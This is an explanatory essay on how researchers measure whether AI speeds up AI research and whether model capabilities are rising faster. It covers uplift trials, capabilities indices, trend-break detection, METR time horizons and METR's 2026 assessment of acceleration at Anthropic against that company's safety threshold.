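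Software engineers have had years of exposure. *Cyborg evals* argues that they now work more slowly without AI than engineers did before language models, and imagines a task that took eight hours in 2024 and takes 20 hours by hand today. If someone with AI can do that task in four hours, AI makes them five times as fast as they would be today without it, but only twice as fast as an engineer in 2024. The twofold figure is the right one for comparing today's pace of research with the pace before AI, and a trial run today would find the fivefold one. (An effect of this kind can't explain the slowdown in METR's first trial, because it would have made AI look better.)

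### Randomising people

METR has also considered randomising developers, so that each uses AI for everything or for nothing. Nobody could then hold back particular tasks. But keen users of AI could still refuse to join, and they would have more reason to, because they might have to give it up completely. This design also has less power to detect an effect, since it can't compare the same person with and without AI.

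Anthropic avoided the refusals by recruiting people who had not yet started using coding agents. *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial, begun in March 2026, that gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists two months of access to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. After six months they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

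There are at least two possible explanations for this. Papers in social science take a long time, so the extra projects may not have become papers yet. Or AI may have made it easy to start projects that weren't worth finishing, which would be Cadillac tasks on a larger scale. We can't tell these explanations apart from a count of projects after six months.

The control group could also use AI, and many did. In the group with free access, 42% used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% in the control group. The shares were 39% and 28% for robustness checks, which test whether a finding holds when the data are analysed in other ways. Because the two groups differed modestly in their use of AI, the effect of AI itself may well be larger than the effect of a free subscription. This difference would be hard to preserve in a longer trial, because regular use of coding agents among the quantitative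 social scientists Anthropic surveyed rose from 20% to 40% between March and October.

Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own. They produced more research than those who hadn't, and an automated grader rated their work more highly. But productive researchers may also be quicker to adopt new tools. Only the random assignment can show whether the agents caused the difference, and it requires researchers who don't use coding agents yet, of whom an AI company probably has almost none left.

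### Randomising the model

If nobody will work without AI, an experimenter can still vary which AI each participant gets. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design from November. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time for the same task, making a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training) run as fast as possible.

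METR calculated the speedup by comparing how long people took to reach the same performance with each model. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight hours. Dividing 8 by 4.4 gives about 1.8, so people were about 1.8 times as fast with the newer model as with the older one.

This deals with several of the problems that spoiled the second trial. Participants have no reason to refuse or to hold back tasks, since everyone gets a capable model and METR chooses the task. Counting only active human time should also make it easier to deal with agents that run unattended. And speeding up a training script is the kind of engineering work AI companies do, unlike much of what earlier laboratory experiments tested. In one such experiment, cited by Becker and colleagues in their 2025 paper, developers were 56% faster with AI at writing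 a very basic web server, a task that had probably appeared many times in the AI's training data.

The drawback of this design is that it doesn't compare either model with working without AI. The uplift from Fable 5 is 1.8 times the uplift from Opus 4.6, which the pilot did not measure. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast on this task, Fable 5 makes them 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 made them 2.5 times as fast, Fable 5 makes them 4.5 times as fast. METR could compare each new model with the one before it and try to work back to a time when people still worked without AI, but the errors would multiply. Five comparisons that were each 10% too high would make the combined estimate about 60% too high.

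A ratio of times can also exaggerate a small difference in results. People who optimise a script usually find the big savings first. If those using Opus 4.6 had found nearly all their savings by the fifth hour, a slightly faster script from the other group would be enough to beat the one they had after three more hours. On a task where progress is steady, the same two models might differ less. Only results from more tasks could show how much this matters.

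The task covered only part of a researcher's job. METR chose the goal and the script, so participants never had to decide what was worth working on. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos Preview system card that the acceleration it saw was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". If that also holds for Fable 5, the pilot tested the part of research where AI helps most. If, as Kwa assumes, half the job is coding and AI doesn't affect the rest, replacing Opus 4.6 with Fable 5 would speed up the whole job by a factor of about 1.3. METR published the pilot as a research note, a format it describes as unpolished, and one task can't support a general figure.

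*We need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests a way to replace the missing baseline. Researchers would estimate how long a task would have taken somebody in 2022, rather than measure how long it takes without AI now, and then time people doing it with the latest agent. For example, the post estimates that a basic JavaScript interpreter, a program that runs JavaScript code, would have taken 80 hours. It estimates that testing 50 tasks that take an hour each with AI would cost about $10,000 per new model, and perhaps ten times that with experts in a field such as AI research.

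That is cheap compared with what companies spend on training, and nobody has to work by hand. But any error in the estimate causes a proportional error in the result. If the interpreter would really have taken 40 hours, the true uplift is half what the study reports. The forecasts in METR's first trial are mildly encouraging, because the developers could tell long tasks from short ones. But estimating uplift this way also requires the hours to be right on average. Researchers could check this with tasks that people timed before they had language models.

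The table shows which way the main biases push each method's estimate of uplift relative to a world without AI.

| Method | Makes uplift look larger | Makes uplift look smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | People count low-value tasks at the time they would take by hand, and misjudge their own speed | Response options too coarse to register partial help; a baseline that includes older AI |
| Randomised tasks | People are out of practice at working without AI | Keen users and the tasks best suited to AI stay out; people count time when only the agent is working |
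| Randomised people | Projects that people start but never finish count as output | The control group uses AI too |
| Randomised models on one task | The task suits AI; small differences in results become large differences in time | The comparison leaves out what the older model already contributed |

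## Measuring whether capabilities are rising faster

Surveys and trials measure what AI does for researchers, but Anthropic's safety threshold concerns how fast its models improve. To measure that, you can plot each model's score against its release date, fit a straight line to the older models, and see whether the newer ones follow a steeper line. The ratio of the two slopes is the capability acceleration.

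The scores have to cover several years of models, which a single benchmark rarely does. GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Newer models score near the maximum on easier benchmarks. A capabilities index covers a wider range of models by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty.

### How a capabilities index works

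Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They assume that one number describes how capable a model is, and that two numbers, a difficulty and a slope, describe each benchmark:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point.

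Suppose two models have capabilities of 2.0 and 2.5, and three benchmarks all have a slope of 4. The models score 50% and 88% on a benchmark of difficulty 2.0, 98% and almost 100% on one of difficulty 1.0, and 0.2% and 2% on one of difficulty 3.5. The easy and hard benchmarks barely separate the two models, so most of the information about the difference in their capabilities comes from the middle one.

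The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown, so a computer estimates them together. It starts with the same values for every model and benchmark, then adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Two models can be compared even if they have no benchmarks in common, as long as other models have scores on both models' benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI likens the result to the Elo ratings used in chess, where puzzles as well as players can have ratings.

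The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. Adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty would not change any predicted score. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The published ECI rescales this so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

Anthropic's internal version, the AECI, uses some benchmarks that only Anthropic has, so its scores aren't directly comparable with public scores. Private tests are useful when public ones are nearly saturated, but outsiders can't check them.

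A single index score leaves out some of a model's strengths and weaknesses. Claude models did better than Ho and colleagues' index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken. An index with more coding benchmarks would rank Claude higher. But the estimated pace of progress depends little on which benchmarks the index includes. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, and the median was 0.54 when Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times with benchmarks dropped at random.

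### Detecting a break in the trend

To look for acceleration, Ho and colleagues fit a line with one bend to the models that set a new record when they came out. They estimate the date of the bend and both slopes from the data. If the second slope is at least twice the first, they count it as a detection.

They tested the procedure on simulated data in which they knew when capabilities sped up. In a typical run, 600 simulated models appear over ten years, and each is scored on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. Capabilities rise linearly until 2027 and then twice as fast, while benchmark difficulty keeps rising at the original rate. When noise was moderate and the speedup applied to every model, the procedure detected the change within two to three months.

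Noise affected detection time the most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of the models sped up, though by much less. A fourfold acceleration was only slightly quicker to detect than a twofold one.

The simulations make an acceleration easier to detect than it would be in reality. Progress speeds up on a single day for all the simulated models, and about 60 of them appear each year. A single company releases far fewer, so we can infer little from the two-to-three-month figure about how soon an acceleration at Anthropic alone would show up.

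False alarms are a bigger problem. When Ho and colleagues simulated progress with no acceleration, the procedure still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If you think there is a 10% chance that progress has doubled in pace, an alarm should raise your estimate only to about 23%, even if the procedure never misses a true acceleration. Ho and colleagues recommend using the procedure to flag cases for further investigation. Epoch AI's summary for general readers gives the two-to-three-month figure but leaves out the false alarms.

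On real data, the procedure found a bend in the trend at April 2024. The rate of progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95, just below the twofold threshold. Adding the sparser data from before 2023 lowers the factor to about 1.7.

### Three measures that bent and one that didn't

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) returned to the question with four measures. Two were the ECI and METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Epoch AI also built an index from several mathematics benchmarks and another from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code.

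This time Epoch AI compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. A flexible curve can fit the past well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier models and checked how well it predicted the next six months. It then added one more data point and repeated the test. Releasing models more often can make progress look faster, so Epoch AI also ran the analysis with scores interpolated for every day between releases.

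The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. For all three, the best fit was a pair of lines, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for those that don't. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so it's unclear from the data whether progress sped up once or has been speeding up continuously.

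WeirdML V2 scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. Epoch AI suggests this is because the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in recent training. But only about a year of the WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration.

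The agreement among the other three measures is weaker evidence than it looks. Three of the benchmarks in the mathematics index were also in Ho and colleagues' version of the ECI. All three measures also rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. That makes those subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for correct results. Epoch AI cautions that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

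### Choosing the baseline

Acceleration is a ratio of two rates, so the size of the 2024 increase in the rate of improvement affects any later claim of acceleration. Suppose a developer now improves by 0.69 units a year, the rate Ho and colleagues found after April 2024. That is almost twice the rate before that date, 1.25 times the average of 0.55 for the whole period, and no faster than the rate since April 2024.

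Reasoning models arrived before AI was doing much AI research, so their effect belongs in the baseline if the aim is to detect AI speeding up its own development. Anthropic's threshold sensibly uses the fastest sustained rate from that period as its baseline. On Ho and colleagues' figures, doubling that rate would mean about 1.4 units a year, roughly four times the pace before April 2024. METR's estimate for Anthropic, reported in EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), also uses a later baseline. By Cotra's account, METR compared the year from October 2025 with the twelve months before, so the 2024 acceleration can't explain the result.

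A late baseline has the drawback of being short. A company may release only a handful of major models in a year, so one unusually good or bad model can change the slope a lot.

### Mythos Preview and the effect of one model

Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 AECI points above a line that rose by 13.6 points a year. At that rate, 5.8 points is about five months of progress.

The size of the acceleration depends on where Anthropic placed the bend. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of about 1.9. With the bend at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of about 4.3. The 67.4-point slope covers only the two months between the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and the announcement of Mythos Preview in April. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, that slope would have been about half as steep.

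Nine days after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which scored close to the earlier trend line. The apparent acceleration now depends on which models are plotted. Opus 4.7 set no record, so a graph of record-setting models still bends upward, but the bend mostly disappears when all major releases are included. Neither choice is clearly right, because Mythos Preview reportedly belongs to a new tier of models larger than the Opus series, and a single line through both tiers mixes the effect of better methods with that of a bigger model.

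A larger training run alone could explain the jump. Greenblatt speculated that Anthropic used around 10²⁷ FLOP. That is roughly in line with the industry's long-run trend for frontier models at the time, but it could have been an unusually large increase for Anthropic.

Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to human research. It interviewed the people involved, who said they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. If so, Mythos Preview is an example of capabilities rising faster, but it gives almost no evidence about how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic gave outside reviewers more detail but didn't publish it, because the advances were commercially sensitive.

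Anthropic may also have been catching up. A company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting ideas that have already worked elsewhere, even if the best models improve no faster than before. Ho and colleagues' index provides some evidence that Anthropic was behind. Claude Opus 4 scored 2.26 and OpenAI's o3, from around the same time, scored 2.51, a gap of about five months at the usual pace of progress. Catching up becomes a less plausible explanation once a company takes the lead.

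Another possible explanation is that Anthropic tuned the model to its tests. Ho and colleagues looked for this kind of tuning by comparing recent benchmarks whose scores AI companies publish with recent benchmarks whose scores they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, about a fifth of a year's progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences of that size. This is reassuring about public benchmarks up to late 2025, but it doesn't rule out tuning to Anthropic's internal benchmarks. Outsiders can't repeat the test on the AECI because they lack the scores.

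Later models can help separate these explanations. A one-off increase in model size should lift the line once and leave its slope unchanged afterwards, while a lasting gain in the speed of research should keep the line steeper. Telling the two apart requires several more models, preferably of similar size.

### METR's November 2026 update

In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

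The size of the speedup again depends on the baseline. METR's original data, from March 2025, showed time horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. Doubling every 3.6 months is 1.9 times as fast as that. But METR had already noticed a possible change to four months in 2024, and the trend is only 1.1 times as fast as that pace. A line fitted over several years could also hide a change in the past few months, so the figure is consistent with a recent acceleration at one company.

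METR estimates a model's time horizon with nearly the same S-curve as the ECI. It replaces benchmark difficulty with the logarithm of the time a person needs for a task, then finds the task length at which the model's predicted success rate is 50%. This method requires tasks that the best models sometimes fail, and such tasks are running out. According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR tested Opus 4.6 early in 2026 and estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

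Calibrating longer tasks takes more human time. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. The new tasks are much longer. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold a year, so a year from now, ten-week tasks would have to replace today's one-week tasks. Few people would be willing to spend ten weeks on a task to calibrate it.

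Errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than the trend. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, found that a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

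An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler's main worry is that METR's harder tasks may have gone to more skilled people, who would have finished sooner than a typical person and made the long tasks look shorter than they are. In that case, METR has underestimated the latest models and progress is even faster than it seems. Testing this would require data that METR hasn't released.

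The update also included tasks that depend on judgment, where models did worse. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Nobody can quickly check a choice of research direction either, so it is hard to train a model to make one by reinforcement learning. If research depends mostly on such choices, a twofold acceleration on an index full of coding and mathematics tasks overstates how much closer AI has come to doing research on its own.

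These results show where models are weak, but not yet how fast they are improving in those areas. If nothing models produce on a test counts as useful, they could have improved a great deal without changing the result, as on a benchmark where every model scores 0%.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a broader case against benchmark trends, using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. He compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time at these companies with the length implied by the models' ECI scores. The implied length is 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. A gap like this could exist at any rate of progress. But Naam also finds that the task length measured at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict, which bears directly on whether capabilities are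 rising faster. Four months is a short period, though, and staff may use AI for different tasks as the models improve.

### Whether "twice as fast" depends on the scale

A ratio of slopes makes sense only if equal distances on the scale represent equal amounts of progress. Probably no measure of AI capability has this property. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness, for example, lacks it. Topaz is at 8, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10, but the step from corundum to diamond is much larger than the step from topaz to corundum. Someone who discovered one each year, in that order, could conclude from the scores that each was harder than the last, but not that hardness was rising at a steady rate.

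Whether time horizons appear to be rising faster can depend on the scale used. Suppose the best model's horizon is one hour and doubles every four months. It reaches 8 hours after one year and 64 after two. The gain is 7 hours in the first year and 56 in the second, so progress is eight times as fast when measured in hours, but steady on a logarithmic scale. METR and Epoch AI use the logarithm, partly because it makes the historical trend roughly straight. This makes a change easier to spot, but it doesn't prove that each doubling is an equal step in capability.

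The ECI's units come from its S-curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100%, and it fitted the scores about equally well, so we can't tell from the data which is right. With the S-curve, a rise from 85% to 95% on a benchmark represents three times as much gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 60%, while with the straight line the two gains are equal. But switching between plausible curves seems to change the spacing of individual models more than the overall trend.

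The mix of benchmarks is harder to dismiss. Many benchmarks that appeared from 2024 onward test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. They also separate models more sharply than older tests did. An index that shifts from general tests to reasoning tests just as reasoning models arrive could bend upward even if models were improving steadily in every area. METR's original tasks have a similar problem, since the short tasks came from a different collection than the longer ones, and the time-horizon trend steepens near the point where models move from the short tasks to the longer ones. WeirdML V2, a single benchmark without such a switch, showed no bend. The slopes in Epoch AI's formula should correct for how sharply each test separates models, but only if scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve.

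Comparing developers can partly show whether an apparent speedup is real or a distortion in the scale. A distortion occurs at a particular score, so every developer's line should bend when its models reach that score, whether in 2024 or 2026, whereas a real change in the pace of research occurs at a particular date. If one developer took a year to get from one score to another and a second took six months, the second was faster on any scale that ranks models in the same order. But the second developer may only have been catching up, and nobody has yet crossed the range that the leader is crossing now.

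The best reply to the objection is to measure progress in effective compute. Effective compute depends only on which models are equally capable, so stretching or squeezing the capability scale doesn't change it. Compute also has a true zero and a natural unit, so it makes sense to say that effective compute is growing twice as fast as before.

The ECI can stand in for this if each additional unit always takes the same multiple of compute. Ho and colleagues examined three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one set of methods at several sizes. Within each family, capability seemed to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, but the slopes differed. A gain of 0.55 units, the usual progress in a year, would take about 16 times the compute on the Llama 2 line and almost 100 times on the Llama 3.1 line. Each family had only four models, all well below today's frontier.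 To find out how much compute a point on the AECI represents at the frontier, Anthropic would have to train models with an old method at a range of much larger budgets.

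## A worked case: the 2026 assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, compared this with an earlier period, and tried to estimate how much of the difference was due to AI. The assessment covers most of the steps from AI tools to more capable models, using internal data that outsiders rarely see.

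### Eleven weeks of access

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

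Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes measurements from several stages of training, Anthropic's analyses of its own speedup, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it depended on Anthropic's test scores for them.

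METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted material. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so METR does not seem to have set out to find a large effect.

### The measured acceleration

The main measurement is the slope of Anthropic's scores on the AECI, its internal capabilities index. Since October 2025, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did during the baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025. At the old pace, the past year's progress would have taken roughly two years. The baseline is longer than the twelve months in Cotra's summary. It also starts close to April 2024, when Ho and colleagues found that the public index began rising faster. The baseline therefore already includes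 almost all of the 2024 speedup, so that speedup can't explain the later one.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty from each model's score, not from the choice of models for the fit.

METR also varied its assumption about how difficulty is distributed among the tasks in a benchmark. This assumption sets the shape of the curve that converts scores into capabilities. Tasks that cluster around an average difficulty give an S-shaped curve, and tasks spread evenly from easy to hard give a straight line. The acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumption, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Ho and colleagues had found that the choice of curve made little difference to the long-run trend. The choice probably matters more here because the acceleration depends on the newest models, which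 score near the top of many benchmarks, where the curves differ most.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. The first is that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean that some of the later rise is not real and 1.9 is too high. The second is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so including the other developers' models may distort the comparison. Ho and colleagues found no clear sign of tuning on public benchmarks up to late 2025, which counts slightly against the second explanation.

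Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a checkable answer. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. At 1.3, Anthropic would have made about 16 months of progress in the past year, and at 3, three years. The estimate also drew on evidence redacted by Anthropic, so it isn't simply the AECI figure rounded up.

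### Models the public hasn't seen

METR dated models by when they became available to most Anthropic employees, because release dates are a poor guide to when a company developed a capability. This also let METR place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of date can matter. Suppose a company's models used to improve by 14 points a year. Its two newest models are 14 points apart and reached employees six months apart, so the models are now improving by 28 points a year, twice the old rate. But the company released the weaker model after one month of internal use and the stronger one after four, so the releases are nine months apart. An outsider using the release dates calculates about 19 points a year, or 1.3 times the old rate. A constant delay would not have caused this error, because the releases would also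 have been six months apart.

The return to the old trend with Opus 4.7 had suggested that the jump at Mythos Preview might be a one-off. The unreleased internal models that followed make a lasting change more plausible. According to Mowshowitz, they raised the estimate from about 1.7, in the system card for a Claude Haiku model, to about 1.9.

Anthropic could have been catching up. Brinsa notes that its progress was relatively slow for a stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was. The comparison is also fair only if METR treated the baseline period the same way as the recent one. If Anthropic had strong unreleased models in 2025 that are missing from the data, the earlier trend line ends too low, and some of the apparent acceleration comes from a more complete record of recent models.

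### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not the whole pace. If the pace at which Anthropic improves its models rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase and other factors for 0.2. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2, so AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2).

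METR is much more confident about training compute. It ruled out faster compute growth, one of the main alternative explanations that outsiders had suggested for Mythos Preview. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI. In interviews with METR, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The staff's figure of about 12 for their own uplift, which Cotra found close to her estimate, came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji reactions. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

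The causes also seem to have changed over the year. METR thinks AI caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, but other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. This fits Anthropic's statement that human research produced the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview. It also means the 80% applies to the end of the period, whereas the 1.9 is an average over the whole year. If AI's share rose steadily from 30% to 80%, for example, its average share would have been 55%.

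If the pace stayed the same through this change, AI's contribution must have grown about as fast as the contributions of the other factors shrank. The pace may instead have risen during the year, and fitting a single straight line to the scores would hide that. METR may have good evidence for its account, but Cotra reports that Anthropic redacted the reasons for believing that AI now causes most of the acceleration.

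### Tadepalli's argument about research compute

Even with training compute ruled out, Anthropic could still have used more compute for experiments. Denain and Wu of Epoch AI point out that the work before a final training run also includes generating synthetic data and training models that the company never releases. A developer could expand all of this without making its final runs grow any faster.

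Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong reason to do so. He uses Greenblatt's formula, with an exponent of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on research compute. In this formula, the benefit of one more chip depends on the ratio of labour to compute. If AI triples what researchers get done, they have three times as many ideas to test, and each extra chip becomes more valuable. If chips cost the same as before, the company should keep adding them until the ratio is back where it started, which means tripling research compute too. Software progress then becomes three times as fast:

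3^0.55 × 3^0.45 ≈ 1.83 × 1.64 ≈ 3

On a logarithmic scale, labour supplies 55% of this speedup and compute supplies 45%. The split is the same for any uplift as long as compute grows in proportion. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, which gives 44% for AI and 36% for research compute. The remaining 20% is for everything else. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, gives these figures and several of the objections he considers.

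The calculation assumes that research compute kept pace with uplift. If research compute was already growing threefold a year, the rate Kwa gives for compute in general, matching a threefold uplift that arrived within one year would have required ninefold growth. Anthropic may have been able to afford that. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put its revenue growth at about tenfold a year. But serving the customers who provide that revenue also takes chips.

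Tadepalli accepts that the cost of extra compute probably rises as a company uses more of it. Anthropic would have to buy more chips or take them from training and customers. The table shows the results of his formula if the cost of one more unit of compute rises by a given percentage each time research compute doubles. It assumes that the uplift is threefold and, as in his calculation, that other factors caused 20% of the acceleration.

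| Rise in marginal cost per doubling of research compute | Research compute relative to its old trend | AI's share of the effect of AI and research compute together | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 55% | 44% |
| 15% | 2.2 | 63% | 50% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 72% | 57% |
| 100% | 1.5 | 78% | 62% |
| 150% | 1.4 | 81% | 64% |

So AI's share is below half only if the marginal cost rises by less than about 15% with each doubling. That seems unlikely when every large developer is competing for the same chips, so the claim that AI caused less than half of the acceleration is poorly supported. The weaker claim, that AI's share is well below 80% once research compute is credited separately, is much better supported. Even if the marginal cost rises 2.5-fold with each doubling, as in the last row, AI accounts for only 64% of the acceleration.

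Anthropic might also have wanted more research compute but been slow to provide it. Tadepalli doubts this, because crediting AI with 80% of the joint effect would require Anthropic to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. He would be "shocked" if frontier developers weren't constantly thinking about how to allocate compute.

One Anthropic researcher told METR that they were now "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". Tadepalli takes comments like this as evidence that compute matters a great deal. But if research compute had grown fully in step with uplift, it would be no scarcer relative to ideas than before. If a researcher has only recently started to find compute limiting, the company's research compute may have lagged behind uplift. However, METR expected no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the following twelve months, which Tadepalli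 explains by saying that Anthropic can assign more compute to experiments.

Raising the exponent on labour would give AI more of the credit, but Tadepalli thinks that if anything it should be lower. Under this formula, a company that chooses its inputs well spends on each in proportion to that input's exponent. Estimates from Epoch AI suggest that AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute, which would put the labour exponent below one half. This check is only indirect for Anthropic, because Epoch AI can't separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other spending.

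### Two meanings of "due to AI"

METR and Tadepalli may agree about what happened at Anthropic. Tadepalli suggests that METR might have credited AI with the effects of the extra research compute, because that compute was only worth having once AI could supply enough experiments to run on it.

Statisticians distinguish the total effect of a cause from its direct effect. The total effect of AI is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without AI, including any change in how much compute Anthropic bought. The direct effect is the difference AI makes when research compute stays on its old trend. In the example with threefold uplift, the total effect is that software progress becomes three times as fast. All of this speedup is attributed to AI because Anthropic would not have bought the extra chips without it. The direct effect is that software progress becomes only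 1.83 times as fast.

Whether to use the direct or the total effect depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how much faster AI has made the world's progress should use the total effect. Research speedup is a direct effect because it holds research compute fixed. Cotra's uplift of 4 to 9 likewise assumes that research compute kept to its old trend. If compute grew along with uplift, an uplift of 2 to 3 would be enough.

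Tadepalli argues that his result favours rules that restrict research compute, such as the caps proposed by the AI Futures Project. The argument holds whether the speedup is attributed to AI or to compute. In the same example, holding research compute to its old trend would cut the software speedup from 3 to 1.83, even if AI was the only reason the company wanted more chips.

Anthropic may have added some of the extra compute for reasons unrelated to AI's usefulness in research. If it expanded its experiments because customer revenue was growing quickly, it would have done so without any researcher uplift, and the resulting gains shouldn't count towards even the total effect of AI on research. To settle this, METR would need to know why Anthropic bought the chips as well as how many.

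### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration requires that capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate and that AI's automation of research be a plausible cause. According to Cotra's summary of the version that took effect in July 2026, the policy distinguishes that cause from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In its Risk Report of August 2026, which covered February to July, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It still rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, finds that Anthropic holds that rating with noticeably less conviction than before, and that its best task-based tests are now saturated.

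The private version was less definite about the factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR worked through the numbers in that version and found that one leading indicator suggested an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This criticism is fair because nobody can measure the acceleration accurately enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

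In the companion review, METR judged the risk from the July models to be low but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgments are consistent, because an early warning is meant to come before the risk is high. The review was more favourable than METR's May review, which found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026).

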